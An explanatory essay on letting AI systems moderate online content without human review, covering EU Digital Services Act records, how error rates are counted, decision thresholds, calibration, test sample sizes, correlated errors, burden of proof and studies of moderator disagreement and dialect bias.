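# Letting AI systems moderate and adjudicate information without human oversight: reliability criteria and the burden of proof

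## What it means for an AI system to decide alone, and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, video or account stays on an online platform, carries a warning label, reaches fewer people or is removed. Adjudication is the narrower task of settling a disputed question about information, such as whether a claim is false or whether a user's appeal against a removal should succeed. Software now does a large share of this work, often without a person reviewing the decision before it takes effect.

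Records kept under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on how platforms moderate content, explain their decisions and handle complaints, give some idea of the scale of automated moderation. According to the European Commission, hosting services must tell users whenever they remove or restrict access to their content, and why. Platforms also file these "statements of reasons" in a public database. In early September 2026, the Commission's front page for the database showed 3.8 billion statements over 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about nine million a day. Many of the reported decisions have little to do with speech, since two of the three most reported kinds of violation concern products and consumer information.

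Whether such a system deserves more trust than a human moderator depends heavily on how often each is wrong and who is harmed by the errors. Published error rates are easy to misread because 1% and 52% can both be correct error rates for the same system, depending on what total the errors are divided by.

### Which decisions

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical instructions for filing statements, lists the restrictions a platform can report. A platform can remove content, disable access to it, make it less prominent, put an age limit on it, restrict interaction with it or label it. It can also suspend or terminate an account, the service itself or payments to a user. Mistakes in some of these decisions do more damage than in others. People can still read a post that was wrongly labelled, but a wrongly banned user loses an audience and perhaps an income, so an error rate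 that people might accept for labels could be far too high for bans.

The list omits ordinary ranking, in which software orders a feed by what it predicts each user will want to see. It includes a verdict that a claim is false only when the platform acts on it, for instance with a label, and files it under a keyword for misinformation. Platforms file no statement when a system examines a post and leaves it alone. Decisions on appeals appear instead in the platforms' periodic transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires those reports to give the number of complaints in which the original decision was upheld, partially reversed or reversed.

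### What part a person plays

A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a person reviewing the case first. With review before action, by contrast, software may find the post, but a moderator decides what happens to it. With human review on appeal only, the software acts and a person looks at the case if the user complains. Staff may also sample past decisions to check how well the system is doing. Some decisions are never seen by a person.

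One platform can run several of these arrangements side by side. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one, so the choice of threshold determines how many cases moderators see. The mix also changes over time. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, AI models have replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. Meta has answered its critics partly by saying that users can appeal, as quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An appeal amounts to human review only if a person decides it, and Meta's statement doesn't specify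 whether a person does.

People can have a great deal of influence over a moderation system without reviewing any individual case. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from the streaming company Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) separate "operationalisation" (writing guidelines, labelling training examples, setting thresholds) from enforcement, which applies the result to a particular piece of content. Someone who writes a harassment policy has not seen the posts it will later be applied to. An auditor who checks one removal in a thousand can estimate how often the system errs, and may get it repaired, but nobody has reviewed the other 999 removals. A company that says people oversee its moderation could therefore mean that they oversee the system or that they review each decision.

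Official records only partly show whether a system decided alone. The DSA database has three settings for a decision (fully automated, partially automated, not automated) and a separate yes-or-no field for whether software detected the content. A post that software found and a moderator removed is therefore a case of automated detection without an automated decision. The European Commission's reporting template blurs this distinction in one column, which is titled "measures taken after detection with solely automated means" but, according to its instructions, should count measures taken solely by automated means, a different and probably smaller number.

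Platforms also fill in the fields in ways that are hard to reconcile. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none of its decisions as automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but classified no database entries as fully automated. The 43% on the database's front page is calculated from labels like these, so it could be much too high or much too low.

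### Three technical means

The simplest technique compares new uploads with a database of known material. Software converts each image or video into a string of characters, called a hash, and searches the database for the same or a very similar hash. Kayyali recounts that YouTube announced Content ID, a matching system for copyright, in 2007, and that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. Matching can find only material already in the database, and Palla and colleagues note that minor alterations could get past the early tools. A single bad entry in the database will cause a wrongful removal every time anyone uploads that file.

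A classifier is a program that assigns content to a category, usually with a score for how likely that category is. People label a large set of examples according to the platform's guidelines, and training adjusts the program's weights until its output fits the labels. The trained classifier can handle new posts, but it also carries over the faults of its training data. Annotators disagree about how to label some content. When a platform revises a rule, relabeling the old examples is often impractical, so the classifier may keep applying the old rule.

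A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text, and it can apply a written policy without a labelled data set for that policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content to be judged. The model returns a probability that the content violates the policy, and the system compares that probability with a threshold. The paper's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography and stated country, so the outcome can depend on who is posting as well as on what the post contains.

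A platform can change the rule by editing the prompt, which is much quicker than labelling a new data set. But models also respond to features of the text that have nothing to do with the rule. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or altering capitalisation and spacing, changed how well models performed. An error rate that a platform measured with one version of its prompt may therefore not hold for the next. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, gives Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as examples of models that apply a supplied policy. Turk judges that such models do not yet work independently on a wide scale because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. Meta's reported changes are some evidence against that judgement.

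### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 new posts, and 1% of them break a rule (the base rate). A system catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts, wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and removes everything it flags.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break a rule | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that break no rule | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

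The 9,900 are wrongful removals, or false positives. The 1,000 are misses, or false negatives. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, which is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it removed, which is 9,900 out of 990,000, or 1%. Even with these rates, precision, the share of removals that were correct, is only 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of the removed posts had broken no rule.

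The low base rate causes this. Innocent posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so 1% of the innocent posts is more than 90% of the violations. If 10% of posts broke the rule, the same system's precision would be 91%. If one post in a thousand did, it would be about 8%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live feed where they are rare.

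Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is even more misleading. Here it is 989,100 out of 1,000,000, or 98.9%. A system that removed nothing would score 99%, because it would be right about every innocent post.

The effect is easy to reproduce with real comments. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a ten-keyword filter on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but removing nothing would have been 94% accurate. It found 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic. Large platforms also report accuracy far above recall. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall for late 2025.

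The "error rate" of the system in the table depends on which decisions are counted. The system is wrong in 1.1% of all decisions, about 1% of decisions on innocent posts, 10% of decisions on rule-breaking posts and 52% of removals. Definitions of technical terms also vary. Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the share of posts left up that break a rule, which is 0.1% here, but the term more commonly means the share of rule-breaking posts that the system missed, which is 10%. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall separately, since a single summary score can hide whether a platform removes too much or too little. The European Commission now asks for accuracy, precision and recall in its template, with separate rows for each type of moderation system.

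Precision also takes much less work to measure than recall. To estimate precision, reviewers check a random sample of removed posts. To estimate recall, they have to look for misses among the posts left up, and in the example only about one in a thousand of those is a miss. Suppose the platform wants to estimate each share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for a random sample, n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − p)/p, where p is the share in question, gives about 106 removed posts for precision and about 94,000 posts left up for the misses. Better sampling can reduce the second number. Wei and colleagues sorted comments into bands by a classifier's score and then sampled within each band, which saved up to half of the labelling in their simulation. The job is still large, and human reviewers have to do it because a classifier that checks another classifier adds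 its own errors.

Every cell of the table also requires a reference label, the answer that scorers treat as correct. Expert reviewers usually supply it. If they cannot agree on whether a post breaks the rule, the decision has no obvious cell, and the error rate depends on how the scorer handles such posts.

### Why ranking is harder to score

A reviewer can judge whether a removal was right by checking one post against one rule. A feed puts many posts in order for one user at one moment, and the next user gets a different order. Suppose a local news report lands in fortieth place, where hardly anyone scrolls. A reviewer can't call that a mistake without knowing where the report belonged. That depends on whether the feed should favour personal interest, recency, accuracy or a spread of opinion, which people can dispute even when they agree on every fact about the post.

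Ranking also leaves few records to count. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict content as illegal or as contrary to their terms, as Trujillo and colleagues set out. This duty covers demotion on either ground, and the Commission's template has a column for demotions and a row for complaints about restricted visibility. None of this applies to a post that ranks low because a model predicts few clicks. Its author gets no notice, has no decision to appeal, and cannot tell from a low view count alone whether the post was demoted, was predicted to do badly, or did not interest people. Outsiders can compare two orderings and measure how each affects what people read or believe, but this measures the difference between two systems without counting the mistakes either one made.

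## How sure a system must be, and who has to prove it

Most moderation systems give each post a score, and someone at the platform sets the threshold that score must reach before the system acts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also removes more innocent posts. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a short calculation turns that judgement into a number.

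### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful removal and C_miss the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

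p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities for the case at hand.

Suppose a platform thinks that deleting a legitimate political joke is nine times as bad as leaving up an abusive one. Its threshold for removal is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If it thinks that missing a link that steals passwords is nineteen times as bad as removing a harmless one, its threshold for links is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05, so it would remove a link that is 94% likely to be harmless. Out of 100 such links, removing them all would wrong 94 people, for a total harm of 94 if each wrongful removal counts as 1. Leaving them all up would allow six thefts, each counting as 19, for a total harm of 114.

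The threshold should depend only on the ratio between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of failing to act. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, a study of how strong the evidence in legal cases should have to be, observes that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change the balance between them. A high threshold for account bans would therefore be justified if a wrongful ban does much more harm than a missed one. The seriousness of bans isn't enough to justify it, because failing to ban a swindler may be serious too.

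The ratio also changes with the action. A warning label harms an innocent author less than deletion does, so a platform could reasonably label a post at a probability too low to justify deletion. Similarly, Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that a platform may offer fewer procedural safeguards when it attaches an information link to every post about 5G than when it removes an entire account.

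Courts face a similar problem. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare present a formula by Kaplan under which a court convicts when the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. According to the notes, this approach assumes that these harms can be quantified and compared between people. That is a demanding assumption for moderation, because a wrongful removal hurts the author, a missed violation hurts whoever the post targets or deceives, and data about posts cannot settle how to weigh one harm against the other.

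Permanent bans raise a further difficulty because they rest partly on a prediction of what the user would post next. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes how some legal scholars have proposed probability thresholds for preventive criminal sanctions, which courts impose to stop crimes that have not yet happened. A platform that applied the same reasoning to bans would need to estimate how likely the user is to break the rules again, as well as how likely it is that they already broke them. It could rarely check its estimate of future violations, since a banned user can no longer post.

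The formula also leaves out the effect of moderation on what people post. Kaplow finds that a threshold of this kind suits the regulation of future conduct, such as licensing drivers or authorising drugs, where the authority only decides whether to permit something. When penalties change what people do beforehand, the right threshold depends on how many harmful acts they deter and how many harmless ones they discourage. Removing a post is mostly a decision about what stays available, but users learn from removals. A platform that becomes more lenient towards satire may receive more of it, and could wrongly remove more posts in total even though each satirist faces a smaller risk. Kaplow shows that stricter proof requirements in law can have the same effect.

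### Why the scores must be calibrated

The calculation needs a probability, and a classifier's score is not always one. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 break the rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, which treats a wrongful removal as nine times as harmful as a missed violation, and a system scores 100 posts at 0.95 when only 70 are violations. Removing all 100 does 30 × 9, or 270, units of harm, while leaving them up would do 70, so following the formula does nearly four times as much harm. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, developers can set the threshold directly from the relative harm of the two errors only if the model is calibrated and the data set is representative and large enough.

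The second condition is easy to break. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on a test set in which half the posts are violations. A score of 0.9 then means the odds are 9 to 1 that a post breaks the rule. The starting odds were even, so the evidence in the post multiplied them by nine. On a live feed where 1% of posts are violations, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of one in twelve. If the platform keeps the old scores and removes posts that score 0.9, eleven out of twelve of those removals will be mistakes.

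Scores can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. If 900 of 1,000 posts scored at 0.9 are violations, the system appears perfectly calibrated. But suppose 800 of those posts are in English, of which 760 (95%) are violations, and 200 are in another language, of which only 140 (70%) are. If the system removes all 1,000, it wrongly removes 5% of the English posts and 30% of the others, a sixfold difference that a calibration check on the pooled posts will not reveal. A platform can avoid treating the scores as probabilities by testing many thresholds on a labelled sample and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm, but the sample must still resemble the live feed within each language.

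### Fewer errors can be worse

Suppose that human moderators and an AI system judge the same set of posts. The humans make 100 wrongful removals and 300 misses, while the AI makes 200 wrongful removals and 100 misses. The AI has made 300 errors against the humans' 400, so a company could truthfully announce a 25% reduction in errors.

Switching to the AI adds 100 wrongful removals and prevents 200 misses, so it leaves users better off only if a wrongful removal is less than twice as bad as a miss (C_wrong < 2 × C_miss).

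| Cost of a wrongful removal : cost of a miss | Total cost, humans | Total cost, AI | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 1,200 | 1,900 | Humans |
| 2 : 1 | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| 1 : 1 | 400 | 300 | AI |
| 1 : 19 | 5,800 | 2,100 | AI |

Platforms made a choice of this kind early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Douek writes that Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020 to stop profiteering. Its automated systems then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, while some scam advertisements kept running. Platforms acknowledged at the time that their error rates would be higher than usual, but went ahead because they judged that failing to moderate would be worse. One can dispute that judgement, but counting errors would not have been enough to make the decision.

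The comparison above also uses only one threshold for the AI. The platform could raise the threshold until the AI made only 100 wrongful removals, as many as the humans. If the AI then missed fewer than 300 violations, it would be better than the humans however the platform weighed the two kinds of error. If it missed more than 300, the humans would be better than the AI at that threshold, although a platform that worried mainly about misses might still prefer the AI at a lower one. A company that reports only one pair of error counts leaves out how the AI performs at other thresholds, and can choose the threshold that looks best.

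Some misses also do more harm than others. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a post's harm as building up for as long as people can view it. On that view, the AI's 100 misses could do more harm than the humans' 300 if the AI missed the posts with the largest audiences. Some researchers argue that even a full account of errors is not enough, because accuracy alone does not make a decision acceptable to the people it affects.

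### How many cases a test needs

Error rates are measured on samples, and a small sample can make a system look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of its automated removals are wrong. Experts review a random sample and find no mistakes. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in n removals would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. The company therefore needs a sample of about 3,000 removals with no mistakes to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If the experts find one mistake, the company needs a sample of about 4,700.

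The figure of 3,000 applies to each claim separately, so a company that wants to make the same claim about each of twenty languages needs about 60,000 reviewed removals. Platforms mark roughly nine million decisions a day as fully automated in the EU's database, and even an error rate of 0.1% would make about 9,000 of them wrong.

Researchers can compare an AI with human moderators using two main kinds of test. The AI passes a superiority test if the data rule out the possibility that it is no better than the humans. It passes a non-inferiority test if the data rule out the possibility that it is worse by more than some margin, which the researchers should fix in advance. Suppose humans err on 100 of 1,000 posts and the AI on 87 of another 1,000. The AI's measured error rate is 1.3 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The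 AI therefore fails the superiority test, passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points, and fails one with a margin of 1 point. Choosing the margin means deciding how much extra error people should accept in return for speed or lower cost, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the result.

Detecting a small improvement takes many more cases. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

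n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 10% and 8.7%, the test needs about 7,900 posts per group, or 15,800 in all. Non-inferiority tests can need just as many. If both deciders have an error rate of 10%, showing that the AI is no more than 2 points worse takes about 3,500 posts per group. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so a margin of 1 point takes about 14,100 per group.

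A paired design, in which the humans and the AI judge the same posts, usually helps. The comparison then depends only on the posts that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the test still needs about 7,900 posts, but experts supply half as many reference labels because both deciders judge the same posts. If the two often fail on the same difficult posts, the test needs fewer posts. Suppose both are wrong on 6% of posts, the humans alone on another 4%, and the AI alone on another 2.7%. The error rates are still 10% for the humans and 8.7% for the AI, but about 3,100 posts are enough.

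All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If a test set of 3,000 posts consists of 300 templates with ten near-copies each, and the system treats every copy alike, the company has effectively run 300 tests. A perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 1%.

### When the same mistake repeats

Near-copies also matter once a system is in use. Suppose 10,000 similar posts arrive, all of them innocent, and each reviewer, human or AI, has a 5% chance of wrongly removing such a post. If many human reviewers judge the posts independently, the number of wrongful removals will nearly always be between 450 and 550. If one model judges them all and the posts are alike in every respect that affects its output, it gives the same answer each time, so there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of 10,000. The average is 500 in both cases, so the two risks can't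 be told apart by error rate alone.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors on any two of the posts increases the typical deviation from 500 tenfold, from about 22 to about 220. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they work from the same guidelines and may have the same prejudices. The gap between a workforce and a model is therefore narrower than the example suggests, though how much narrower would have to be measured.

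Correlated errors can also concentrate the harm on a few people. If the 10,000 posts come from 500 users who wrote twenty each, independent reviewers would wrongly remove one post per user on average, and practically nobody would lose all twenty. A model that misreads an expression common in one dialect might remove every post by 25 users and none by anyone else. The total is still 500, but those 25 people can no longer use the platform. An appeal will not help them if the same model decides it, whereas a second, independent reviewer with a 5% error rate would correct 95% of the first reviewer's mistakes.

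Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed this problem mostly in connection with hiring and lending. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions are not generally a moral concern in themselves, but become one in special circumstances. One example is when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be arbitrarily excluded everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe a related worry that applicants could be locked out of a whole market when a shared algorithm scores them badly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the 2021 paper presents this as a common concern without explicitly endorsing it.

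Hedden and Raghavan think the worry is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate one firm turns down may be the next firm's first choice, because everyone ranked higher has already been hired. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in one model of a hiring market, a shared algorithm does not seem to gravely endanger overall welfare.

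This defence does not carry over well to moderation. Platforms have no fixed number of places for posts or accounts, so banning one user does not make room for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes when each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, but they consider this unrealistic for jobs because it assumes extra vacancies. Platforms, however, do apply fixed scores. Suppose five platforms each wrongly ban 1% of innocent users. If they all rely on one model that gives the same verdict everywhere, 1% of them lose access to all five. If the platforms' errors are independent, about 4.9% lose access to at least one, but only one innocent user in ten billion loses all five. The number of bans is the same in both cases, but Creel and Hellman's concern gives a reason to prefer the second, since a person with four platforms left can still reach an audience.

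Hedden and Raghavan note, however, that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every outcome depends on a single algorithm. A platform that discovers the misread expression can change the model once and restore all the affected posts, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of reviewers. Combining several different models can also reduce errors. If three models each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs only 0.7% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar data may. Hedden and Raghavan consider such combinations at least as good as separate algorithms in principle, but are unsure whether they are feasible.

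### Who has to produce the evidence

Tests often end without a clear winner, and then the outcome depends on who had to prove what. In the example with 1,000 posts per group, the AI made 87 errors and the humans 100. With this same result, the humans keep the job if the AI must be shown to be better, but the AI takes over if it may do so unless someone shows it to be worse.

"Burden of proof" can mean the strength of evidence required, the duty to produce evidence, or the rule for breaking ties. Kaplow distinguishes the three and analyzes the first. The dispute over automated moderation is mainly about the other two, but his analysis still helps because approving a moderation system resembles approving a drug. He writes that an agency weighs the size of a drug's possible benefits and harms, as well as whether the drug is more than 50% likely to do good.

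One reason to put the burden of proof on the deployer is that the platform holds the posts, the scores and the appeal records. Outsiders can collect examples of bad removals, but they can't draw a random sample of removed posts, and they have little chance of estimating how many violating posts the system misses. Douek noted in 2021 that platforms' claims about the accuracy of their automated tools were unverified and that little was known about the tools. She argues that some error is inevitable, so platforms and regulators must choose which errors to prefer, and that this requires much more openness about error rates. She does not assign the burden of proof to either side, but probably only the platform could supply those rates.

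The platform also saves on reviewers' wages by making the change, while users suffer much of the harm from mistakes. If inconclusive evidence counts in favour of deployment, the platform has a reason to test badly. A trial with 50 posts will almost never show that an AI is worse than a human, because the sample is too small to show much either way. Counting inconclusive evidence against deployment means the platform has to pay for a test large enough to settle the question.

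Those who want equal treatment reply that nobody ever proved the existing system reliable. Platforms did not have to pass a test with 7,900 cases before they hired their first moderators. Requiring such a test only of AI protects the existing system, however bad it is. Delay also does harm. If the earlier figures (100 wrongful removals and 300 misses for the humans, 200 and 100 for the AI) describe one month, each month of waiting prevents 100 wrongful removals but leaves 200 more violations online. Where a miss is the worse mistake, that is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of certainty.

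A related debate concerns transparency. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, respond that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in two kinds of situation. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument of Zerilli and colleagues, reconstructing it as two claims: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Even if the first claim is true, the second is doubtful, since humans and AI could both be too opaque.

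The argument is even weaker when extended from transparency to errors. One cannot call it unfair to demand more proof of an AI's reliability on the grounds that it makes no more mistakes than humans do, because that is what the proof is supposed to establish. Evidence that human moderators are inconsistent lowers the standard an AI has to meet, but it does not show that any particular AI meets it.

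The two sides disagree less than they appear to once the duty to produce evidence is separated from the rule for who prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced. The complaint that nobody tested the human system is a good reason to test it now, and the platform holds the records for that system as well as for the AI. Both positions therefore support requiring the platform to measure its moderators and its AI on the same random sample and publish both results. One can also hold the moderators and the AI to the same error target, or have a regulator set one, as the UK does with accuracy standards for certain detection tools.

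There is still dispute over what should happen when the results are inconclusive, and a single rule for all cases would be a mistake. Kaplow observes that the law uses different defaults, requiring people to get permission before they drive but requiring the state to justify confining them. A one-month trial that adds labels to 1% of posts does little harm if it goes wrong and produces the missing evidence, so it would be unreasonable to demand conclusive proof beforehand. For permanent bans across a whole platform, inconclusive results should be resolved against the new system, because its errors may be correlated and a later correction cannot restore a user's lost income. Asking more of a model than of a new human moderator before it starts is not a double standard, because a moderator with poor judgement affects only one queue and a bad model can affect all of them.

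### Automating only the confident cases

A platform can let an AI system act alone on the posts it classifies with very high confidence and send the rest to people. Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot does the first of these, reverting only the edits it scores as most likely to be vandalism.

The cost calculation extends to this arrangement. Let c be the cost of a human review, including the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's mistakes. The system should act by itself only to remove a post when (1 − p) × C_wrong is below c, or to leave it up when p × C_miss is below c. With C_wrong = 9, C_miss = 1 and c = 0.3, it removes posts with p above about 0.97, leaves up those with p below 0.3 and refers the rest to a reviewer. If reviewers become scarcer and c rises, fewer values of p lead to a referral. At c = 0.9 none do, and the single threshold of 0.9 returns.

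The size of that band matters because the quality of human review depends on how few cases the AI sends. According to figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. Referring 0.1% of those posts would give each reviewer 4,000 a month, or about 200 per working day. Referring 1% would mean about 2,000 a day, which leaves no time for careful judgement.

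Fixed thresholds also use reviewers inefficiently, according to Lykouris and Weng. The numbers of posts and available reviewers change, so a band that works on a quiet morning can create a long queue during a crisis, and harmful posts stay visible while they wait. Human review also helps more with a type of post that mixes harmless and very dangerous examples than with a predictable type that has the same expected harm. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review when the expected harm from relying on the AI exceeds the harm from the delay the review would cause, estimated from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. However, their model assumes that a reviewer always judges a post correctly, which makes human review look better than it is.

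A method called learning to defer drops that assumption. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the aim as minimising the combined loss from the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the human's errors on the cases it passes on. In the paper's content moderation example, developers compare moderators' past decisions with the correct labels and train the system to predict which posts it judges better and which the moderators do. This can differ from sending people whatever the AI is unsure about. If the AI is 60% reliable on posts in some slang and the available reviewers, who don't know the slang, are 55% reliable, passing those posts on makes the results slightly worse and uses up reviewers' time.

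When an AI system defers difficult posts to human reviewers, it complicates any later comparison between them. The reviewers' error rate rises even if their judgement has not changed, because they now see mainly difficult posts, while the AI's rate falls because it keeps the easy ones. If the AI had an error rate of 2% and the reviewers 15%, we could not tell from those rates which is better on the same post.

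It can also hide the AI's worst mistakes. Lykouris and Weng point out that only the posts sent to reviewers yield new labels for training. If a model is confidently wrong about a certain expression, it decides those posts without a reviewer, and the training data never include the correction. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving some review capacity for posts whose labels would teach the system most. Those labels improve the model, but to measure its error rate, a platform also has to send reviewers a random sample of the decisions the AI made alone, without showing them its verdict. That sample has to include posts the AI confidently left up, which otherwise reach a reviewer only if a user reports them.

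## Studies of human judgement: disagreement and bias among moderators and fact-checkers

Two reviewers who see the same post often disagree, and neither may notice that prejudice has affected their answer. This is a problem for platforms that check their AI against human reviewers, because the check assumes that the reviewers are right. A company that calls its system "better than human judgement" could mean better than one hurried moderator, a panel of specialists, or the average verdict of twenty strangers. Studies of annotators, volunteer moderators and fact-checkers give some idea of how much these standards differ.

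### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two moderators, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 posts.

| | Ben removes | Ben keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana removes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana keeps | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts, but most of that agreement would occur even if they made their choices at random. Each removes 10% of posts, so by chance they would both remove 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and both keep 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which adds up to 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining 18 points that they achieve:

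κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. κ is low here because Ben would have kept half of the posts Ana removed. If each had removed 50 posts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.80. Values of κ are therefore hard to compare between data sets with different shares of violations. Fleiss' kappa extends κ to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings, and can count "false" against "true" as a bigger disagreement than "false" against "mostly false".

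For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge 1,351 tweets from two data sets that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a κ of 0.48. They agreed 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally, but κ was only 0.30. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement on the first question and 63% on the second.

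The workers' ratings also matched the data sets' original labels only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59 for one data set and 0.33 for the other (0 means the ratings are unrelated and 1 means a perfect linear match). Developers who train or test a classifier on such labels rely on answers that a new group of people would partly change.

These workers gave opinions about offensiveness, whereas moderators apply a written policy, which probably reduces disagreement, though perhaps not by enough. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which annotators disagreed widely even when they had a definition of toxicity to follow.

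Disagreement between moderators also sets a minimum for their error rate. If a post has one right answer and two moderators disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Two moderators who disagree on 24% of posts must therefore have an average error rate of at least 12%. The true rate could be much higher, because both may be wrong on posts where they agree.

### Inconsistency and bias

Some disagreement is random. A moderator may keep a post on Monday and remove a nearly identical one on Friday because she is tired or misreads it.

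Unlike random inconsistency, bias pushes judgements in the same direction on the same kind of post, so a majority vote doesn't remove it. A team that reads a certain dialect as aggressive may have high agreement, as measured by κ, and still be wrong about every harmless post in that dialect. A platform can measure random inconsistency by showing moderators the same posts twice, some weeks apart. To find bias, it has to compare their mistakes across topics and groups of users, which requires reference labels from people who don't share the bias.

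### Dialect and the beliefs of annotators

The dialect researchers have studied most closely in this context is African American English (AAE), which is common among Black Americans but not unique to them. In 2019, Sap and colleagues used vocabulary to estimate the probability that each tweet in the two hate-speech data sets was in AAE. Tweets with a higher probability were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first data set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

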